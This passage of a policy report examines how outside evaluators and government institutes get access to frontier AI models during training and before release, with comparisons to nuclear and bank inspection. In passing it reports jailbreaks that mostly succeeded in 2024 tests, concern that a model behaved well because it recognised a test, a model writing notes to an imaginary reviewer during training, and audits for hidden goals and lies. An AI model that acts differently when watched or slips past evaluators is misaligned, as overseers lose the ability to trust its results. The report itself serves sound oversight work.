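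Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant gains and AL3 for step changes. Nobody knows on 19 April which of these the example model will be, which is a reason to start at AL3 for the first model built on new pretraining and accept a lower level for its successors.

More access does not always improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it had access to, then measured its success at three tasks.

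| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger auditor |
| Catching a developer that reports the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access to the model |
| Spotting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, with little gain from more |

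More access sometimes made no difference or even hurt when the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not seen in training, while using a larger auditor continued to help. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can negotiate over terms. A developer that refuses to show its model's internals could instead let the auditor ask more questions and provide more chips.

None of these tasks measures hacking ability, so the exchange rates would not carry over directly to a checkpoint test. The task with the substituted answers is closest to a risk officials would face, because a developer could secretly answer their questions with an older checkpoint. On that task, extra questions were a poor substitute for deeper access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a goal that researchers had hidden in it, while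 a team that could only question the model did not.

### What have companies agreed to?

Company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September 2026. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep a pledge worded that way by hiring testers a week before release.

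The chief executives' promises go further. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that OpenAI's Sam Altman followed Amodei in promising independent evaluators employee-like access, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the commitments cover training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI has since published principles for third-party assessments.

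Anthropic has published the most detail about its arrangement. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises that embedded evaluators will be able to "watch models take shape in training", but acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

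On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes, the team has six people, with company equipment, desks in the offices and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

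The access allows embedded evaluators to watch models take shape, but none has yet published an account of following a run from beginning to end. This is unsurprising, since METR's team arrived only seven weeks ago. Anthropic has postponed its next frontier pretraining run until January at the earliest, so the team could be there when the run starts.

### What did METR see, and what did the public see?

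On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It shows that outsiders can learn a lot about training but may be able to share little of what they learn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

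Anthropic showed METR figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, internal models' test scores, and forecasts of a future model's results (METR's report, quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An official trying to forecast the example model's abilities would want nearly all of this information.

METR publicly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether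 its findings depended on them. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Without METR's access, outsiders would have known only the more reassuring version of Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

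The assessment was also slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. These findings became public 113 days after 15 July, which is longer than the example run's entire pretraining.

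### Has any outsider tested a model in the middle of training?

METR based its November assessment on records and interviews and did not test a checkpoint. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR had come closer to this kind of access earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to what it described as their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR did not present these as checkpoints from unfinished runs. The difference can be small when a company uses early versions of a model internally, as Anthropic's staff began doing with Mythos Preview on 24 February, about a week into METR's testing period.

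Outside testers have also worked with checkpoints of models that companies were about to release, and with versions without safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues describe.

Anthropic regularly tests snapshots of its own models during training, which shows that a company can evaluate a model before it is finished. The missing step is letting outsiders run such tests and report the results. It is hard to say how well this would work, because the evidence so far comes from small research models and from companies testing themselves.

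### GovAI's recommendations

The most detailed plan for embedded evaluators comes from Charnock and colleagues, whose lead author worked on it at GovAI, an AI policy research centre. They want assessments to run continuously and to cover at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models remain aligned throughout their life. The alignment assessments would involve evaluators during training. They also want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers to have to explain any refusal.

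Their terms for publication are stricter than those METR accepted in November. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Anthropic's October terms fall in between, because they limit redactions to certain categories but let the company interpret those categories.

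A senior employee responsible for safety would be accountable for the company's response to the findings. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. As the practice matures, they would go to a government body as a last resort.

In the example, an evaluator who saw the hacking results on 16 June could tell the senior employee that afternoon. The government might not hear until both the company and its board had had time to respond, and the next quarterly report might not appear until the end of September. That order makes sense for a flaw that the company can fix itself, but the FRONTIER Act's seven-day report to the government would be better for a new ability that banks and hospitals need to prepare for.

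### Theft, secrets and staff time

A checkpoint becomes worth stealing long before the run ends. By the formulas in the previous section, the second half of the data lowers the example model's final loss by no more than about 0.01. A thief who took the 19 April copy could lower the learning rate, finish the training on other data and get a model nearly as strong as the developer's pretrained model, though probably worse at programming.

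Evaluators are also targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The incidents are a good argument against sending checkpoints to evaluators, but a weaker one against letting evaluators test them on the developer's premises, because the evaluator would then have no copy for attackers to steal.

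Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work on site, because they see and hear more than they need to. Even a remote tester who sees only the probability of each word can work out parts of a model's design. Evaluators who serve several companies might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate work areas, background checks and waiting periods before evaluators move on to other work. But few people can do these evaluations, and long waiting periods would leave even fewer available.

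Anthropic's redactions protect secrets but also keep evidence from the public. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence published so that others can judge it. A checkpoint test could meet much of this demand. The public mostly needs to know what the model can do, so evaluators could publish that and give only a government the details of how the developer trained it, which are most of what a competitor wants. The November assessment was harder to divide this way because its subject was the pace of the research itself.

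Staff time seems the weakest objection to outside access. Fifteen interviews in eleven weeks is fewer than two a week. A company would also need people to set up secure access and answer questions, but a standard contract and one employee assigned to the evaluators would save much of that work. The burden would be greater if testers wanted a specially prepared checkpoint every month, because the engineers who could make it are also running the training.

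### Could evaluators stand up to the company?

Gyges thinks METR cannot check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

METR's account of the pilot in early 2026 supports part of this criticism. METR let each company leave the process without public notice. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures makes it easier to trust. Its November report also put Anthropic's speed-up higher than the company's public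 statement had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR just repeats what the company wants to hear.

Evaluators can also face financial pressure. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment, which makes the second condition easier to meet. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so an alarming report on a leading model could hurt that business. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Governments could charge all large developers a fee and use it to pay evaluators, which would at least stop companies from rewarding lenient ones.

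Evaluators' lack of legal power is the most serious weakness. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority. By 15 December, it plans to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Until a law exists, evaluators most need the right to tell the public when a company has refused them something important or ended their access. A report that a developer had shut them out in the middle of a run might be the clearest warning they could give, but under the terms of the early 2026 pilot, nobody outside would have heard it.

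## How long have government testers had before a model's release?

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have been testing unreleased models since 2024, two years before METR's evaluators were embedded at Anthropic. Like those evaluators, the institutes depend on the companies' goodwill, and they usually get a model when its training is over or nearly over. In the best-documented recent case, the British institute had less than a week. In most other cases, the public doesn't know how long the testers had.

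### The joint tests of 2024

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), after a summit in 2023. MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, dates the first American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. These agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. AISI's American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump and renegotiated both agreements.

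The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says only that they had access for "a limited period". The testers asked the model questions, gave it tasks as an agent, had scientists probe it, and tried to get past its safeguards. In the US institute's comparison, it solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best other model. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers a model should refuse, mostly worked, even ones already public.

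The institutes gave Anthropic these findings before the release but called them preliminary, because with more time and resources they could have tested more widely and might have reached different conclusions. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* is equally vague about how long they had.

The red teamers who tested o1 for OpenAI had longer. According to OpenAI's system card, they had access from October to early December and could use snapshots from different stages of training. Some of those snapshots were therefore of an unfinished model, though the card doesn't state how early in training the first one was taken.

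### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). The report concerned o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers had less than a week, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

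The newspaper compared this with six months for GPT-4, which slightly overstates GPT-4's testing time because OpenAI's six months also included safety research and improvements. According to Windows Central, the same report said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, so a tester who had the model for a week would probably have missed them.

Charnock and colleagues found that short tests were normal at Anthropic too. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

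The known cases are below. The table includes o1's red teamers and the o3 testers for comparison, although they were not government testers.

| When | Model | Tester | Time before release | Type of access | Same version as released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US and UK institutes | Unknown | Questions, agent tasks, jailbreaks | Unknown |
| December 2024 | o1 | US and UK institutes | Unknown | Use of the model before release | Unknown |
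| October to December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI's red teamers | About two months | Questions through an interface | No, several earlier snapshots |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days | Unknown | Reportedly often an earlier version |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside evaluators | About a week | Unknown | Unknown |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Unknown | Unknown |
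| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Up to May 2026 | More than 40 evaluations, not all before release | CAISI | Unknown | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Unknown |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None | None | Not tested |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The entry about earlier versions of OpenAI's models comes from a brief summary of the newspaper's report (Borgmann, in *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*), so it deserves less weight than the other entries.

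AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* dates AISI's access to April. If that is right, AISI again had less than a week with the model before the announcement on 7 April.

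CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Some of the evaluations covered leading models that were unreleased at the time. CAISI may therefore have seen models much earlier than the other rows suggest, perhaps during training, but the announcement gives no dates. Reuters reporters Rozen, Acharya and Shakil wrote in June that details of the new agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

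### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the minimum score for a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify, even though biology was one of the four areas the institutes tested in 2024. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

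The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. They can then give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners are due to get the model, which may be well before the public does. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, makes the same point and adds that the order does not define a trusted partner. A company that gives a hospital group early access on 17 August could give officials access from 18 July, even if the public release is not until September.

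The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a company that gave officials the model for two days would still comply. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats the cut to 30 days as a concession to companies.

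According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the framework could fall short if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Outsiders cannot judge whether the criteria are too narrow because the benchmark is classified. They also cannot judge whether the reviews are too short because the government has not published how long they last.

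### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, the White House went through the document with companies in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) calls the framework "recently completed", but a Fortune article published the same day (Forlini, 2026) describes a "current draft", so the framework may still have been changing.

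The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. By early November the administration had declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

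Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the length of the review or the rules for choosing partners secret seems much weaker. Publishing them would not help anyone cheat, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether the government normally gets 30 days or three.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their cybersecurity models. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this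 may feel it has little choice about a "voluntary" review, so officials could get more time than the order's wording suggests.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre (now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name) had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Their tests could be just as good as before, but a political office could learn of an awkward result first and influence what happens to it.

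### Who gets to test first?

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. It did not give the UK's AISI access beforehand, which was the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The exclusion worried people in the British government and at AISI, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

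A likely explanation emerged later that month. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before allies got the models. Anthropic said that access to Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. But the request did not stop AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before its release.

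On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed course, and that companies could again share models with AISI before release. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

If one government has to wait for another to finish testing, it has less time to run its own tests. For example, if a company makes a model available 30 days before its partners get it and CAISI tests it alone for the first 20, AISI has ten days, or about seven working days. The American concern about security is understandable, but both institutes could test separately at the same time, as they did in 2024, using the company's own interface so that neither holds a copy of the model.

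Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by arguing that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. The Next Web countered that one withheld model might not amount to a policy. The later news about Washington's request supports Newton-Rex's argument, because AISI lost its access through a decision it had no say in.

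### What can testers find in a week?

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI had at most a quarter to a third of that time with Sonnet 4.5. The full American window of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 working days, so a developer that allowed all of it would just about meet the European figure. The 14 days that some in industry wanted would have given testers 10 working days, half the European figure.

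According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can use existing benchmarks and standard prompting to find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full abilities, or repeat a test that went wrong.

The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much testing time can matter. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model usually scored well below human experts. The American institute then gave it bioinformatics tools, and it sometimes beat the experts. If the testers had run out of time after the first experiment, their results would have been much more reassuring.

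Short tests also make it hard to tell whether a model is behaving well or only appearing to. Apollo Research found little deception in Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test. To find out, testers would need to vary their scenarios and study the model's reasoning, which is hard to do in less than a week.

Computing budgets and staffing also limit government testers. In July 2026 AISI warned that tests that use little computing can understate a model's hacking ability, because a model may succeed only when testers let it do much more computing per task (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An institute with a month to test could therefore still miss something serious if its computing budget is small. Charnock and colleagues assume that a longer test means more hours of expert work,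 but Koopman reports that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave with stress. Extra days won't help much if the same few people have to test overlapping releases.

### What has the testing changed?

The clearest effect so far has been on safeguards. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described working with AISI and CAISI to test and strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The UK government reported that AISI's first two years of tests showed safeguards improving across the industry, though every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

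Testing safeguards shortly before release can still be useful because the developer can often fix flaws quickly. If AISI finds a jailbreak on Monday, the company may be able to block it before a release on Friday. But if testers find a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, the company can't easily train it out in the last few days. It would have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or accept the risk.

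AISI's findings on Mythos Preview mostly helped people outside Anthropic. The company had already restricted the model, and security experts widely cited the findings when deciding how worried to be. But defenders received the findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, when selected companies already had it.

### How much earlier would access have to start?

In the example run, training ends on 7 August and the model comes out on 7 September. The table shows when testers would get access under each arrangement if partners and the public received the model on the same day.

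| Time before release | Access starts | Stage of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, more than AISI had with Sonnet 4.5 | 31 August | Last week of testing |
| 14 days, as some in industry wanted | 24 August | Testing |
| 20 working days, from the Code of Practice | About 10 August | Third day of testing |
| 30 days, the maximum in the order | 8 August | First day of testing |
| 90 days, the maximum in the May draft | 9 June | First day of post-training |

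Even the order's full 30 days would begin the day after training ended. To count as mid-run visibility, a week-long test would have to start at least 24 days earlier. The 90 days in the May draft would have covered all of post-training, so testers would already have had the model for a week when its hacking skills were discovered on 16 June. In this example, cutting the maximum from 90 days to 30 therefore removed all access during training.

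The order leaves two ways for the government to get involved earlier, but officials can't insist on either. If partners get the model before the public, the window moves earlier by the same number of days, as in the case of the hospital group. The developer could also ask the NSA on 16 June, 83 days before release, whether its unfinished model was covered.

Testers who wanted 20 working days and results before training ended would have to start around 10 July, 59 days before release, while the model was still changing. Charnock and colleagues point out that even when outsiders test a model in the last 20 working days before release, the finished version may differ from the one they tried. But testers could spend July building the software, writing new scenarios and finding out which tasks need the most computing. When the final version arrived in August, they could rerun the tests within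 days and concentrate on whatever had changed.

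## What do inspectors in nuclear power and banking, and monitoring boards in medicine, show?

Government testers usually see an AI model late, and only because the company lets them. Nuclear and banking inspectors have worked inside the companies they oversee for decades, with a legal right to be there. Their successes and failures help show how useful that access is, and the failures are at least as informative.

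### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It began with a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and launched the full programme in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The agency wanted to know more about conditions at the plants and to check the owners' claims itself. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors. They read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them.

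NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. NRC tries not to leave a site without an inspector for more than three working days in a row. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the staff can't predict.

In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70*, written six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, Davis (1979) asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make plant owners provide offices for resident inspectors and let inspectors in immediately. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". AI executives promised something very similar in 2026, but the law requires plant owners to grant this access and forbids their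 staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

A resident inspector cannot personally shut down a reactor, but one who sees a dangerous practice must alert the plant at once, even if waiting would produce better evidence for a fine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine the owner or change, suspend or revoke the plant's licence. In the 28 years to 2004, it ordered only one operating plant to shut down. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where it found control-room staff asleep in 1987.

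Inspectors who spend years at one plant may start to see things the way its managers do. NRC therefore limits a resident inspector's stay at a site to ten years. The limit was seven years in 2022, and NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) records the same increase for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. Under NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, they must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and their managers assess their objectivity annually.

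A ten-year limit would have little effect at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. The week at another site would be more useful, because an evaluator who had seen how OpenAI monitors its models could compare Anthropic with it. It would also make both companies more nervous about their secrets.

The NRC's funding model may be easier to copy than its rotation rules. In 2004, fees on the businesses it regulates supplied about $546 million of its $626 million budget. Those businesses fund the regulator but cannot switch to a more lenient inspector.

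### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the plant's reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was left to hold the pressure. It wasn't designed to do that, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

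The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant while the corrosion was happening. Its investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years despite many signs. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes those signs in detail.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| After a repair in 1999, unexplained leakage stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, compared with 0.06 or less in earlier years | NRC did not pursue it because the limit was 1 gallon |
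| FirstEnergy had to clean acid from the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | The cleaning became routine maintenance |
| Rust particles collected in the filters of radiation monitors | NRC's reports called such problems a distraction for the staff |
| Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid on the lid | A FirstEnergy official said he had shown them to a resident, who did not remember them and said he would not have thought them important |

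The resident inspectors had access to the evidence but did not know what it meant, though others at NRC did or should have. The agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and two plants had found serious corrosion on their vessel lids in 1987. Yet the regional inspector who oversaw the check of the lid in 2000 had not heard of NRC's warnings about this. The regional office was short of staff and considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it paid the plant less attention.

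NRC also responded badly once it suspected a problem. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, it asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised and let the plant run until mid-February. GAO found that NRC had no guidance for deciding when to close a plant, so it had used its guidance on licence changes instead. NRC underestimated the risk, and even its estimate was above the level it normally accepted.

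The NRC later calculated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, so the delay did no harm. But the agency did not know that when it agreed to wait.

A similar failure could happen during a training run. The leak at Davis-Besse grew to between two and four times its old rate while staying far below the limit. A model's score on a hacking test could climb quickly from one checkpoint to the next without reaching the level at which a company has promised to act. Evaluators should report the trend as well as whether the model has reached that level. The NRC tells its own inspectors not to track or chart minor problems, and mostly leaves that to the plants. That may be reasonable for a well-understood reactor, but it would be a poor rule for AI.

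Nuclear inspectors also have decades of known failures to learn from, yet trained inspectors still missed a kind of corrosion that their agency had been writing about for over 20 years. AI evaluators have less history to draw on. When Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training, nobody could look up what had happened in earlier cases. AI evaluators will surely miss things too.

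Good results can make inspection look unnecessary. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others it had made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant and argued that the industry's record justified the cuts. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, including some significant ones. Both claims could be true, but the record comes from plants that were under inspection, so it can't show how they would have done with less inspection.

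### Bank examiners and the problems they found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners working full-time inside the largest American banks. The law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs. Throughout the year, they read internal reports and question managers. They can lower the bank's confidential rating, begin formal enforcement or demand that the bank fix a weakness.

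Bank examiners, like nuclear inspectors, are subject to rules meant to keep them independent. Charnock and colleagues point out that, for a year after leaving, certain senior examiners may not take paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar wait for AI evaluators would protect secrets and make it harder for a company to reward a lenient evaluator with a job.

Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the most intensive form of supervision, but the Federal Reserve had a team watching it. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

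The Federal Reserve's review (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When supervisors did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to get them fixed quickly. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that "supervisors failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

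The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, 16 months before the collapse, supervisors had criticised its management of liquidity (its ability to pay customers who wanted their money back). They were also planning to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they had finished.

The supervisors had warnings for over a year and still ran out of time. Examiners wrote up a problem, the bank proposed a plan, and the examiners checked its progress. Each step was reasonable by itself, but together they took far longer than the final run on the bank, which lasted about a day and a half. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, quotes a letter in which Barr also blamed a change in policy for weakening supervision. Examiners are less likely to press a bank hard if their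 superiors have signalled that they shouldn't.

Evaluators at AI companies could easily end up with a similar backlog of open findings. A company might agree that its monitoring has a gap, promise to fix it after the next release, and start another training run in the meantime. A deadline would help, along with an automatic consequence for missing it. For example, a developer could agree in advance that staff may not use an unfinished model as an agent while a serious finding remains open.

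The two fields are also both secretive. Bank ratings and most findings are confidential, partly because publishing them could start the bank run that supervisors want to prevent, so depositors at Silicon Valley Bank did not know about the 31 findings. AI has less reason for this kind of secrecy. A published warning about a model's hacking skills may embarrass its developer, but it can't make the model better at hacking, and it gives possible victims time to prepare.

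### Inspections timed by the speed of the danger

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. To set its inspection schedule, it first estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a goal for how soon it should detect that enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, has gone missing.

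| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure, unused compounds of the same materials, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The more directly a country could use the material in a bomb, the sooner the agency wants to know that some is missing. But the goals are a compromise. On these figures, a country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its bomb parts about three weeks before the month was up. Weekly visits would close that gap, but they would cost much more and intrude further on the countries inspected. Cameras and seals cover some of the time between visits.

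None of the reporting schedules for AI has a comparable basis. BIS's proposed quarterly notices and California's quarterly summaries are based on the calendar rather than on how fast a model can become dangerous. The IAEA's approach would start with that speed, which also determines whether a warning comes early enough.

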